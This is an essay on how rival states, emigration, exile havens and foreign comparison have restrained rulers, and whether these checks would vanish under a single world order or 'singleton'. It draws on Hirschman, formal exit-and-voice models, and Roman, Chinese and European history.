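# Rival states, emigration and exile as checks on rulers, and their loss under a single world order

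## What a singleton is and which outside checks it would remove

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this political meaning, which he explained in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). No singleton has ever existed, and every oppressive regime so far has shared the planet with states and people it did not control. Foreign armies have defeated such regimes, subjects have fled them, exiles have worked against them from abroad, and subjects who stayed have seen from better-run neighbouring countries that life could be different. These pressures are outside checks, meaning that they depend on people, territory or states beyond a government's control. A government of the whole world would face no outside checks, and some writers have concluded that a bad one could last for an extremely long time, or even for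 ever.

### Bostrom's definition

Bostrom's definition requires the agency to have two powers. It must be able to prevent any threat, foreign or internal, to its own existence and supremacy. It must also be able to exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. An emperor who could beat any foreign army but had to fear his own palace guard would lack the first power. A world court that nobody could abolish, but that nobody had to obey, would lack the second. Writers on AI strategy still use the definition, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces it in a footnote.

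A singleton could take very different forms. It could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine strong enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. In Bostrom's stranger cases, no one is in charge. For example, a moral code might tell its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, the holdouts do better by joining, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

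This is why he calls the concept much broader than that of a world government, which is only one type of singleton. All types of singleton can solve global coordination problems such as arms races, and his case for a singleton rests on that ability. The definition does not settle how life inside a singleton would feel. A singleton could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed it.

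Whether an agency is a singleton depends on whether anyone outside its control can act on it, and has little to do with its size. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations lay within reach. The universe could hold many singletons, provided they were too far apart to affect one another. No historical empire has been a singleton; Rome, for example, had Parthia on its frontier.

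### The list of protective mechanisms

Bostrom says that states can go bad too, but that a singleton that goes bad takes a whole civilisation with it. He lists several things that, in a world of many states, limit the damage when a country stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system. Other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene. Some of its people may emigrate. Technology and science may seep in from elsewhere, and more flourishing societies may serve as a model for its reformers or revolutionaries. He concludes that "these protective mechanisms would not operate in a bad singleton," and gives no further argument.

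Some of the checks on Bostrom's list disappear by definition, since nobody can invade or emigrate from an order that covers everything within reach. The loss of the checks involving technology and example is less certain, because they depend more on societies being different than on their being foreign. A province can learn from another province, and people in a badly run region can envy a well-run one under the same supreme authority. Bostrom partly concedes this in a parenthesis, where he suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain an internal ecology of different societies to reduce the danger. The definition doesn't rule out a bad singleton doing the same, which it might do out of neglect or because variety was useful to it. But in either case, the supreme agency would have the power to suppress any comparison between those societies.

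The outside checks can be sorted into four channels, which are military competition, emigration, havens and outside benchmarks. Under military competition, a badly run state falls behind in wealth and weapons, so its rulers must reform or risk being overtaken or invaded by a better-run rival. People who emigrate take their labour, skills and taxes with them, so a government that wants to keep these has to treat its subjects better. Havens are territories where defectors, dissidents or fallen rulers are beyond the reach of the state they fled. They let opponents organise in safety and let a ruler give up power without expecting to die for it. Outside benchmarks are other societies whose results let subjects and officials judge how well their own is governed.

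Imported technology is not treated as a separate channel here because it matters to the argument mainly in that governments copy their rivals to keep up, and foreign goods show people what they lack. Havens are not a separate item on Bostrom's list, but they deserve to be because they work through small numbers of people. A dozen exiles with a printing press may stay active in politics even if a million emigrants settle down and forget it.

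### Exit, voice and movable wealth

The usual terms for discussing emigration come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who introduced them in a 1970 book and applied them to governments in Hirschman (1978), *Exit, Voice, and the State*. People who are unhappy with an organisation can stay, complain and try to change it, which Hirschman calls voice, or they can go elsewhere, which he calls exit. In politics, voice ranges from petitions and voting to revolt. Exit means leaving the state, or moving one's money or work out of it.

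When exit is easy, people tend to use voice less. Among the Nambikuara of central Brazil, whom the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss described in 1944, families would leave to join another band if their chief was too exacting, kept too many women for himself or handled food shortages badly. Hirschman was cautious about how well this checked bad rule, because anthropologists had recorded little about whether bands that lost members then improved. He could only infer some such improvement from the fact that the bands had not all merged into one. He also noted that these societies were no match for centralised ones that allowed no exit, so military competition had worked against the freedom to leave.

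Hirschman traces the political case for exit back to the eighteenth century, when it concerned money more than people. Montesquieu says in *The Spirit of Laws* that medieval princes tortured Jews to get their wealth. Under King John of England, one man had a tooth pulled each day for seven days, then paid ten thousand marks of silver to keep the eighth. Montesquieu thought the letter of exchange, a written order to pay a sum in another place, ended this practice because it let merchants hold their fortunes in a form that no prince could see and send them anywhere. After that, princes had to "govern with more prudence than they themselves could ever have imagined". Historians now treat his claim that Jews invented the letter of exchange as a legend, but the mechanism does not depend on who invented it.

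Adam Smith made a similar point about taxes in a passage that Hirschman quotes. Land is visible and cannot be moved, while capital is easy to hide and move. The owner of capital is "properly a citizen of the world", and if the state pries into his affairs or taxes him heavily, he will take his capital to a country that leaves him alone. When the capital leaves, the work it supported stops and the sovereign's revenue shrinks. Smith thought this explained why governments that tried to tax capital had settled for very loose estimates of it. In 1778 the French statesman Turgot hoped that emigration would restrain rulers too. He wrote that the asylum America now offered to the oppressed of all nations would oblige European governments to be "just and enlightened".

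These are arguments about incentives, with an example or two, and they support fairly modest conclusions. Smith's version explains light taxes on capital but not free speech or fair trials, and a prince might treat bankers gently while he starved his peasants, who could not move. Hirschman complained that by the 1970s capital often fled when a government proposed to tax the privileges of the rich or to spread the gains of growth more evenly. Capital flight therefore restrains rulers whether they are trying to do harm or good.

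Hirschman also asked what happens when people have nowhere to go, as would be true of everyone under a singleton. He argued that owners of capital in the largest and most powerful countries could not credibly threaten to leave, so they turned to voice, trying to sway opinion and policy and making concessions where the system plainly needed reform. If that holds generally, people who could not leave would express their discontent in other ways. Emigration can even help a bad government by removing the people most likely to oppose it, an effect known as the safety valve. Hirschman remarked that the ships leaving nineteenth-century Europe carried many actual or potential anarchists and revolutionaries.

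So the loss of exit might leave a world government facing more opposition from its own people. But Hirschman's examples of voice were Victorian England and the twentieth-century United States, where people with a grievance could publish and organise. A bad singleton would presumably forbid both, and by definition it would have the means to do so. His reasoning shows that blocked exit can strengthen voice, but it gives no reason to expect voice to succeed against such a government.

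### Three claims that need different evidence

People feared a state without equals long before the word singleton existed. Immanuel Kant, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*, preferred separate states, even at the risk of war, to their merger under one superior power. He argued that laws lose force as a government expands, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He objected to monarchy on that scale more than to unity itself, since his ultimate ideal remained a world republic of free and equal individuals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) explains.

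Kant thought a universal despotism would be terrible but would eventually collapse. Recent writers mostly share his fear of it but don't predict its collapse. Ilya Somin, a law professor writing on The Volokh Conspiracy, reasons that rival governments might overthrow a totalitarian regime, or might unsettle its subjects by their example, as happened in the Soviet bloc. A global regime would face neither risk, he writes, so it "could easily last longer" than any before it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that the constitution of a future global government could last an extremely long time with the help of AI and without competition from other states.

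Such passages contain three claims: that outside checks mattered in the past, that a singleton would remove them all, and that rule without them would be permanent. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Whether outside checks mattered is a historical question. In a 2005 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian regimes were short-lived and asks whether this was inherent in them or an accident. Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Communist Party fell from power in 1991 without a military defeat. To learn what outsiders contributed to such endings, we would have to compare regimes that were more and less exposed to them. Some channels may well have mattered more than others, and it could turn out that military competition mattered a great deal and emigration only a little.

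The claim that a singleton would remove every outside check is partly true by definition, since there would be no rival state to invade it. The rest is a forecast that depends on how a world order would govern its regions, whether it would let them differ, and whether anyone could settle beyond its reach. Past regimes offer little evidence on these questions, so the forecast has to rest mostly on arguments about future technology.

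Permanence does not follow even if both of the other claims are true, because governments also fall to coups, botched successions, revolts and slow decay. Suppose, for illustration, that foreign pressure accounted for half of a regime's yearly chance of falling, and that this chance stayed the same from year to year. Removing the pressure would double the regime's expected life but would not make it permanent. When Bostrom says that a singleton "might be perpetually stable", he cites surveillance, mind control and other security technologies that would stop internal challenges, and does not mention the absence of outsiders. Caplan does connect internal stability to foreign rivals. He argues that a totalitarian state's survival depends on its choice of successors, and that as long as free rivals exist, it must expose those successors to demoralising outside influences or fall dangerously behind.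 On his account, some failures that look internal therefore have foreign causes.

By Bostrom's definition, a singleton can already prevent internal threats, which almost settles whether a revolt could topple one. It remains open whether a government with no outsiders would acquire that power and keep it over centuries, as its leaders, machines and aims changed. No one has observed such a government, so the evidence has to come from models of how regimes fail, the internal causes that ended past governments, and judgements about which of those causes advanced technology could remove.

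## Formal models of exit, protest and comparison between governments

Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models of several of the outside checks. Each model lists the players, their possible moves and how much each player values each outcome. The modeller then works out what the players would do if everyone chose their best available option. This can't show that any real ruler behaves that way, but it helps identify the assumptions an argument about exit depends on. Such models are also useful for studying a singleton, because a modeller can remove the outside world by changing one number.

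### A game of exit, protest and silence

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between one citizen and one government. Before the game starts, the government has taken something from the citizen, such as money or a civil right, whose value is set at 1. She can leave and get E, the value to her of life elsewhere, stay silent and get 0, or protest. Protesting lowers her payoff by c, which can represent anything from a lost afternoon to a prison sentence. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or refuses, and if it refuses she must choose again between leaving and staying.

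The government keeps the 1 unless it gives way. It also gets L, the value of a loyal citizen's work, investment and support, as long as she stays.

| What happens | Citizen gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She stays silent | 0 | 1 + L |
| She protests and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She protests, the government refuses, she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She protests, the government refuses, she stays | −c | 1 + L |

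Suppose that E is 0.4, c is 0.2 and L is 1.5. The citizen has a decent place to go, protest is fairly easy, and the government values her loyalty more than what it took. We can solve the game by working backwards from the last decision. After a failed protest she would get 0.2 by leaving and −0.2 by staying, so she would leave. The government can foresee this. It would get 1 by refusing her and 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way. At the start, she can therefore expect 0.8 from protest, 0.4 from leaving and 0 from silence, so she protests and gets her property back.

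Suppose now that E is −0.4 and everything else stays the same. This value could stand for a guarded border or for a world with nowhere else to go. After a failed protest, the citizen would get −0.6 by trying to leave and −0.2 by staying, so she would stay. The government still gets 1.5 by giving way, but it now gets 2.5 by refusing, because it keeps both the citizen and her property. It would therefore refuse, and protest would only leave her 0.2 worse off, so she does best to stay silent.

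The government needs its citizen as much in this case as before, and needing her more wouldn't help her. If her loyalty were worth 100, the government would still refuse, because it has her loyalty either way and would get 101 by refusing but only 100 by giving way. Reducing the burden of protest to almost nothing wouldn't help her either.

A citizen with a good exit option cannot always win a concession. If E stays at 0.4 but L falls to 0.8, the government would rather have the property than the citizen. It would refuse any protest, so she leaves immediately with her 0.4. Leaving helps her but does not improve the government. Clark and colleagues call a government dependent if L is above 1 and autonomous otherwise. In their game, a government gives way only if it is dependent and the citizen could really leave. If E is very high, say 0.9, she leaves without protesting, even though a dependent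 government would have backed down. They think this helps explain why rich people under repressive regimes so often move abroad when they might have forced a concession.

In a longer version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. A government that depends on people with good exit options leaves them alone, because if it took their property they would protest and it would back down. These people get what they want without having to protest. The article's example is the Wallenberg family, which reportedly controlled 40 per cent of the Swedish stock market in the late 1990s and whose motto means "To be, not to be seen". Silence is therefore hard to interpret. North Koreans may say little because their government doesn't need them, or because it needs them badly and knows they can't leave.

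The trapped citizen's one hope is to bluff. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* includes a variant in which the government can't tell who is able to leave, so people without an exit can protest alongside people who have one. With the payoffs above, the government does best to give way if the chance that a protester could leave is at least 1/L, or two in three when L is 1.5. A world government would be less uncertain about who could leave, at least by emigrating.

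Read literally, the game implies that a government with no outside could take from everyone and hear no complaint. But *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* uses "exit" far more broadly than Hirschman's essay on the state does, to include voting against the incumbent, moving savings, putting a child in a private school, and working less or half-heartedly. A singleton's subjects could still do some of these things, so the end of emigration would not necessarily push E below zero. E would depend on how closely the government could watch people's work and punish slacking, and L might also fall if AI did the work instead.

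Oil states give some idea of what happens when L falls. A government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less, and the three authors use this to explain why oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian rule. They also note that oil did not undermine democracy in Norway, Canada, Britain or the United States, which had strong institutions before the money arrived. In their account, people who can leave, and who suspect that the government will need them less in future, have good reason to demand binding institutions while they still have leverage. A singleton that grew out of democracies might inherit such institutions, but the game doesn't show that they would survive a government that no longer needed anyone.

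### Whether trapped people organise

All of this assumes that citizens can act together. Clark and colleagues say in a footnote that they consider cases where the collective action problem doesn't arise or people have already solved it. The problem arises because everyone benefits from a successful protest whether or not they took part, so each person is tempted to leave the risk to others. In a large population, overcoming that temptation may be the hardest part of opposing a government.

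*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach, 2006) treats organising as a choice citizens make within the game. Leaders and citizens divide a pie of size 1. If the citizens leave, they get q<sub>C</sub> and the leaders get q<sub>L</sub>. These add up to less than 1, so there is a joint gain if the citizens stay. Citizens who haven't organised receive a take-it-or-leave-it offer worth exactly q<sub>C</sub>. Citizens who have organised bargain as a group and get q<sub>C</sub> plus half of the joint gain. Organising reduces their payoff by w, so they do it only if w is less than half the gain.

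To see how this works, let the leaders' fallback be 0.2 and the cost of organising 0.3.

| Value of exit to citizens | Half the gain from staying | Do they organise? | Citizens' share | Share minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | No | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | Yes | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.4 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.1 |

As in the game of Clark and colleagues, citizens end up worse off when exit gets worse. But the share that the government concedes falls only while people put up with the worsening deal, then jumps once the deal is bad enough to be worth fighting. People for whom exit is worth nothing still win 0.4 of the pie, though they spend most of it on the fight.

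The citizens win something because Gehlbach assumes that if the talks fail, they walk out and leave the leaders with 0.2. In a world with no other state to move to, the walkout would have to be something like a general strike or a revolt. If the leaders could manage nearly as well without the citizens, there would be almost nothing to bargain over and no point in organising. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, who often quietly accepted months without pay. The worst arrears were at firms that dominated their local labour markets and had little reason to fear that workers would quit, but having few other places to go didn't make these workers militant.

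In 2022 the political scientist Leonard Schoppa criticised modellers for treating exit as the only real source of power, when Hirschman wanted to show that people who can't leave may achieve a great deal by speaking up. He argues that modellers leave out the most important part of politics when they assume that people have already solved the problem of collective action. He also says that Gehlbach's model, like that of Clark and colleagues, shows voice to be powerless without exit, which seems unfair to Gehlbach given the bottom rows of the table.

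Schoppa's own account starts from protests that succeed with little harm to participants if enough people join, but end badly for them if too few do. Each person's decision therefore depends on what they expect others to do, and a population can shift suddenly from quiet to revolt. He borrows an example from Luis Medina, in which a dictator wonders whether he can safely raise the price of water fivefold. Nobody can do without water or find a cheaper substitute, so the increase hits everyone at once and each person can guess that the neighbours are just as desperate. Social ties also help people act together, and they are strongest where people rarely leave their neighbourhoods and workplaces. Blocked exit therefore makes collective action more likely, through both shared hardship and stronger social ties.

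He also thinks protest can work long before it threatens to bring down a government, because it gives rulers information. A sensible dictator would double the price of water, perhaps triple it, and pull back when people started to organise. Even a ruler who only wants revenue benefits from knowing when peasants are about to eat their seed corn. Schoppa cites Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to tell how much tax people could bear.

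When he combines the two mechanisms, he finds that government responsiveness falls and then rises as leaving gets harder. Governments respond well when leaving is very easy, because people's threats to leave are believable, and when leaving is impossible, because people organise. In between, leaving is too hard to be a good threat but still attractive enough to weaken the will to fight, and many people neither leave nor organise. If he is right, slightly loosening a closed border could make a government less responsive.

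People who cannot leave a country might be more willing to protest, but this may matter little when failed protests are severely punished. Suppose that joining a successful protest is worth 1 to a person and joining a failed one is worth −0.5, ignoring the temptation to let others do the work. Someone with an exit worth 0.4 will join only if she thinks the protest has better than a 60 per cent chance of success. Someone with no exit, whose alternative is to stay silent and get 0, will join at anything above 33 per cent. But if the government shoots protesters, so that joining a failed protest is worth −10, the person with an exit needs about 95 per cent confidence and the trapped person about 91, and neither is likely to be that confident.

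Schoppa's curve assumes that the burden of protesting is modest and fixed. That assumption fits schools and health care in democracies, which he discusses, much better than it fits a bad singleton. In Gehlbach's model, leaders always want to make organising harder. They are ambivalent about blocking exit, because it lets them offer people less but makes people more likely to organise. A world government would leave people nowhere to go whether it wanted to or not, so it would have even more reason to spend heavily on preventing them from organising. Schoppa regards the matter as unsettled and asks for experiments and observational studies. East German records of emigration and protest bear on it directly.

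### What a neighbour reveals about a ruler

The models so far also assume that people know when their government is robbing them, but often they can't tell. High taxes may come from a greedy ruler or an expensive year, and only the ruler has seen the accounts. Besley and Case (1992), in *Incumbent Behavior*, showed how comparison with a neighbouring government can help people tell the difference, which economists call yardstick competition.

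Suppose that a country's public services cost 100 in an ordinary year and 120 in a drought year, and that both kinds of year are equally common. Half of all rulers are honest and charge what the services cost. The other half are thieves who add 20 for themselves. Subjects see only the tax bill. If it is 100, their ruler must be honest, and if it is 140, he must be a thief. But a bill of 120 is equally likely to come from an honest ruler in a drought year or a thief in an ordinary year, so subjects learn nothing from it about which kind of ruler they have.

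Comparison with a second country that has droughts in the same years can show whether a home ruler who charges 120 is stealing. If the second country's ruler charges 100, there was no drought and the home ruler is stealing. If the second ruler charges 140, there was a drought and the home ruler is honest. If both charge 120, either both are honest or both are stealing, and the comparison can't show which.

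Without the neighbour, the chance of having a thief who can hide behind a bill of 120 is one in four. With the neighbour it falls to one in eight, because the thief can hide only if the neighbouring ruler is also a thief. The benefit therefore depends on some governments being honest. If only one ruler in ten were honest, nine thieves in ten would have a thief for a neighbour. The benefit also depends on costs in the two countries rising and falling together, since a neighbour whose costs move independently is no guide to costs at home.

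Besley and Case found that when rulers plan ahead, comparison between governments can raise taxes for a while, although voters get rid of bad rulers sooner. Some corrupt rulers steal less in order to win another term. Others see that a better-run neighbour has made their re-election hopeless, so they take as much as possible before leaving office.

For evidence, the two economists looked at the re-election bids of US state governors between 1960 and 1989. Governors who raised taxes were more likely to lose or retire, but less so if neighbouring states had raised theirs too. The simple correlations with a governor's defeat were weak, at roughly 0.15 for a tax rise in the governor's own state and −0.10 for a rise in a neighbouring state. But the pattern held when they allowed for income growth and for governors setting taxes with elections in mind.

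These were states under one federal government. A singleton with self-governing provinces could likewise have yardstick competition between its governors, and might even welcome it as a way of catching corrupt ones. This competition would be much less useful as a check on the supreme authority itself. If the centre skims 20 from every province, every province's bill rises by 20, and comparing provinces won't reveal the theft. People could still compare the present with the past, but costs change over time, so it would again be hard to tell theft from a bad year.

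The model also assumes that voters can dismiss a ruler once they learn that he has governed badly, which subjects of a dictatorship cannot do. Comparison with another government might give those subjects a grievance or lead officials to lose faith in the ruler, but the model includes neither effect.

### Rulers who block progress

Military competition affects rulers differently, by punishing those whose countries fall behind. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain why the prospect of more tax revenue isn't enough to make every ruler want a richer country. In their model, a new technology or a better institution, such as a working legal system, raises output at no cost. But it can also disrupt the political order by enriching the ruler's competitors or stirring up unrest in places where he has no troops. A ruler may therefore prefer to keep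 his country poor rather than risk losing power.

Suppose that a new technology would raise output by a fifth but cut the ruler's chance of keeping power from 80 to 60 per cent. If current output is worth 1 to him while he holds power, allowing the technology is worth 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72 and blocking it is worth 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. He therefore blocks it, and his subjects are poorer than they would have been.

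If the ruler also faces a dangerous neighbour, he might have an 80 per cent chance of avoiding conquest with the new technology, but only a 67 per cent chance without it. Multiplying his earlier payoffs by these chances makes allowing the technology worth about 0.58 and blocking it about 0.53. He fears his own subjects as much as before, but he now lets the technology in because he fears the foreign army more.

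If the neighbour disappears, the ruler goes back to blocking new technology. A singleton would not necessarily stagnate, though, because Acemoglu and Robinson also show that blocking depends on how secure the ruler is at home. A ruler facing fierce competition innovates because his subjects will throw him out otherwise. A ruler whom nobody can remove also innovates, since the new technology makes him richer and puts him in no danger. The rulers who block are in between, secure enough to hold on for now but likely to risk losing power if they allow a change.

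A singleton that fully met Bostrom's definition would have no internal threats to fear, and so no political reason to hold back technology. The model therefore doesn't support the idea that a bad singleton must decay through backwardness. But a world government that was still consolidating its power would have such a reason, because it would still have domestic rivals but no longer any foreign ones, and it would have an enormous amount to lose. In the model, the more a ruler gains from office apart from taxing new industries, the more likely he is to block them.

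Even then, rulers might not block new technology forever. Rulers in the model sometimes fall, and each successor adopts the technology that his predecessor refused. Once the economy is advanced enough, the gains from growth can outweigh the other spoils of office, and then even an insecure ruler stops blocking. But reaching that point depends on rulers continuing to fall.

Acemoglu and Robinson use their model to interpret nineteenth-century industrialisation. The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary resisted railways and factories for fear of revolution, and the Russian elite changed its attitude after losing the Crimean War. In Japan, pressure from the United States and the European powers had a similar effect. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that these readings are speculative. Russia and Austria-Hungary had strong rivals all along and still held out for decades, which counts somewhat against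 the power of foreign threats. Their rulers apparently changed their minds only after a defeat in Russia's case and a revolution in Austria-Hungary's.

More technology would not necessarily improve the lives of a secure ruler's subjects. In this model he always charges the highest tax he can, which is limited by people's ability to retreat into informal work he cannot tax. This is another kind of exit, and it would exist inside a singleton too, unless the government could see everything people made and sold.

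### Where the predictions conflict

The sharpest disagreement is over what people do when they cannot leave. In Clark and colleagues' game, people with nowhere to go stay silent, while Schoppa expects them to be more willing to organise than people in any country with a partly open border.

The conflict is over whether people can hurt a government without leaving. In the game that Clark and colleagues solve, any damage from a protest is the same whether the government gives way or refuses, so it can't affect the government's decision. A strike that lasts until the government gives way would instead do more damage if the government refused. In the earlier example with E at −0.4, refusing was worth 2.5 to the government and giving way 1.5, so a strike that lowered the value of refusing by more than 1 would make the government give way, even though nobody could leave.

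Clark and colleagues could fairly reply that a strike is a form of exit in their wide sense, since the strikers are withholding their loyalty. Schoppa grants that against a purely selfish and well-informed government, a group has to be able to threaten rebellion or desertion. Their positions are therefore closer than they sound. They leave open whether a government with no equals could make strikes and rebellions so dangerous for those taking part, or so harmless to itself, that the threat of them would not restrain it.

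Without other countries for comparison, people would find it harder to organise against gradual abuses. Medina's dictator gets into trouble because everyone notices a fivefold rise in the price of water. Had he taken the same amount through slightly worse hospitals and slightly higher taxes in every province, his subjects might never have agreed that he was taking anything. Schoppa's mechanism should therefore work better against sudden, visible abuses than against slow ones that people cannot compare with conditions abroad.

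Whether protest succeeds would also decide which prediction about technology applies. If trapped people organise, they make their ruler insecure, and he may block anything that could strengthen them. If they can't, he can safely let the economy grow and keep whatever proceeds his subjects can't hide.

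## Historical comparison of empires without equals and systems of rival states

In *Of the Constitution of the Roman Empire in the Age of the Antonines*, a chapter of his history of Rome's decline, Edward Gibbon (1776) compared the divided Europe of his day with the Roman Empire. He thought that the example of other kings, the advice of allies and the fear of enemies would somewhat restrain a modern tyrant. Anyone the tyrant persecuted could escape across a nearby border, start a new career and perhaps take revenge from there. But the Roman Empire "filled the world", and once one man ruled it, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies".

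Gibbon knew that Rome had not conquered the whole world, but beyond its frontiers he saw only ocean, desert, hostile tribes whose languages no senator spoke, and dependent kings who would gladly hand back a fugitive to win the emperor's favour. He overstated the case a little, since the Roman general Quintus Labienus took refuge with the Parthians during the civil wars and led their army into Roman Syria in 40 BCE. But an empire can evidently deprive its subjects of havens without conquering everyone, as long as its neighbours are poor, hostile or obedient.

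Romans did sometimes kill their emperors. Officers of the Praetorian Guard, the emperor's household troops, murdered Caligula, and palace servants murdered Domitian. Nero's fall set off a civil war, and four emperors died violently within eighteen months. These killings removed individual tyrants without ending despotic rule. After Caligula's death the consuls proclaimed liberty and governed Rome as a free commonwealth for forty-eight hours, while the Guard chose Claudius to replace him. Gibbon says that the conspirators wanted to save their own lives and had no quarrel with the emperor's authority. Apart from those eighteen months, he found only three minor rebellions in the 220 years after Augustus established the system. Roman despotism was therefore much more stable than the number of murdered emperors suggests.

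### China before and after the Qin conquest

In the Warring States period, between 475 and 221 BCE, several kingdoms fought for control of what is now China. Hui (2005), in *The Dynamics of State Formation and Transformation*, argues that the wars forced ambitious rulers to bargain with their own people, whom they needed to fight and die. She says these rulers allowed open debate among the "Hundred Schools" of thought, let subjects seek justice and appeal to higher judges, and provided land grants and welfare. She regards these concessions as citizenship rights, which appeared in China long before they did in Europe.

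Rulers also competed for people who could move. In the book of Mencius, a philosopher of the period, King Hui of Liang complains that he ships grain to famine districts and neighbouring kings don't, yet his population doesn't grow and theirs don't shrink. He plainly expected peasants to compare kings and move to the better one's state.

Officials also moved between states. Li Si, a native of Chu, made his career in the rival kingdom of Qin. When the king of Qin ordered foreign-born advisers to leave in 237 BCE, Li Si persuaded him that expelling them would strengthen his enemies. Qin conquered the last of those enemies in 221 BCE. Eight years later Li Si, by then chancellor, proposed burning privately held copies of the classics and the philosophers' works. The historian Sima Qian recorded these events about a century later, under the dynasty that had replaced Qin, and had reasons to discredit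 it. Still, the order of events fits Hui's argument, since Qin tolerated foreign thinkers while other courts might employ them and turned against the schools of thought after no other court was left.

Qin was already harsh before it conquered its rivals, which is a problem for this reading. Tanner Greer, in The Scholar's Stage's *Why Didn’t China Give Birth to Democracy?*, points out that Qin came out of a state system much like Europe's, and that no later dynasty controlled the Chinese elite so tightly. If rival states and open borders give subjects bargaining power, the elite should have been stronger in the Warring States period than under later emperors, but it seems to have been weaker. Competition apparently rewarded the kingdom that was best at registering, taxing and conscripting its own people.

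Hui offers part of an answer in a review of another scholar's book. War led ancient Chinese rulers to build up their states' capacity, whereas early modern European rulers hired mercenaries and borrowed from international financiers. This made European kings dependent on people who could refuse them. On this account, a hostile neighbouring state benefits a ruler's subjects only if the ruler has to ask others for the means to fight it.

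Qin ruled a united China from 221 to 206 BCE. Sima Qian dates the first revolt to 209, when floods delayed a party of conscripts who believed that the penalty for lateness was death. They rebelled because they thought the punishment for rebellion could be no worse. The story may be propaganda, as surviving Qin statutes set only a fine for labourers who turned up late. In any case, Qin's own subjects overthrew it without help from a foreign state, which counts against the idea that a government without equals must be durable. But after only fifteen years, people still remembered the rival kingdoms. Many of Qin's subjects had grown up in them, and members of the old ruling families led some of the rebel armies.

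The Han dynasty then rebuilt the empire along similar lines. Huang and Yang, in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, note that every later dynasty, including those founded by foreign conquerors, followed the Han design, and that the imperial system kept many of its original features well into the nineteenth century. As in Rome, it was far easier to remove rulers than to end their kind of rule.

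### Europe's division and its exiles

No one restored the Roman Empire in the west. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) reviews the attempts. Justinian reconquered Italy and North Africa in the sixth century, but within decades his successors nearly lost everything to enemies on two sides. Charlemagne's empire declined as Vikings, Magyars and Muslims attacked it from different directions. The Holy Roman Empire had become a loose federation of German principalities by the thirteenth century. The historian Walter Scheidel argues in *Escape from Rome* (2019) that this long failure made modern freedom and growth possible, because it left power divided among states and, within each state, among kings, nobles, towns and the Church.

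The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that rivalry between states protected thinkers in particular. A prince who silenced a scholar might lose him to a rival, and because educated Europeans read the same languages and wrote to one another, a book banned in one country could still reach its readers from another. Ko and colleagues quote his remark that many of the most innovative intellectuals "took advantage of" the competitive states system. Mokyr's argument requires a shared culture as well as political division. A French exile in Holland could find a printer and an audience, while a Roman exile among the Germans had safety at best. Gibbon also noticed this shared culture, remarking on how alike the European states were in religion, language and manners.

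Pierre Bayle was one such exile. He taught philosophy at the Protestant academy in Sedan until Louis XIV closed it in 1681, then moved to Rotterdam and wrote against religious persecution. The French authorities couldn't reach him there, so in 1685 they arrested his brother Jacob, who died in prison a few months later. John Locke fled England for the Dutch Republic in 1683, when the English government was arresting his political associates. The government wanted him back, so he lived for a time under a false name. He returned in 1689, after a Dutch army had landed in England and James II had fled.

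Refuge in the Dutch Republic protected Pierre Bayle, John Locke and their work, but it did less to restrain the kings they had fled. Louis XIV had enemies on all sides and subjects who could leave, yet he outlawed Protestantism in 1685, the year Bayle's brother Jacob died. Locke's side won with the help of an invading army. The historical record also favours successful exiles, because historians write about those whose books lasted and seldom about those who starved abroad.

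### Parliaments, taxes and collapses

Dincecco and Wang (2018), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development Over the Long Run*, quantify the contrast between Europe and China. They adapt Clark and colleagues' game of exit and protest to model a ruler who needs money for defence and a wealthy elite who can pay, bargain or leave. Between 1000 and 1799, Europe had nearly 85 sovereign states on average and China had 1.5. Europe had 856 recorded major land conflicts in that period and China had 1,468. Most of the European conflicts were between states, while more than 65 per cent of the Chinese ones were rebellions and civil wars.

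Dincecco and Wang argue that European elites won parliaments because they could threaten to move to a neighboring kingdom and take their money with them. Chinese elites held their wealth in land and had no rival state to move to. When the emperor ran out of money during the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–1864, he asked the local gentry for help. They paid, and in return they received a larger quota of school places, which improved their sons' chances of entering the civil service. Earlier revolts had also left the state stronger. The Ming dynasty placed its garrisons in districts prone to rebellion, and those districts still have a heavier government presence today.

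Greer reads the Taiping bargain the other way, as the gentry increasing their share of power by using the emperor's need. In his view, the Confucian civil service served some of the functions of a parliament, since its members had estates all over the empire and often tried to limit what an emperor could do. He also doubts that exit was so difficult, because the records are full of clans and disgraced officials who fled to the hinterlands or the borders. He names three systems of rival states that produced no Western-style parliaments: Warring States China, Japan during its civil wars of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, and India after the Mughal empire broke up. These cases are his strongest objection, because they suggest that division was at most one factor in the development of representative government, and a comparison of just two regions can't identify the others.

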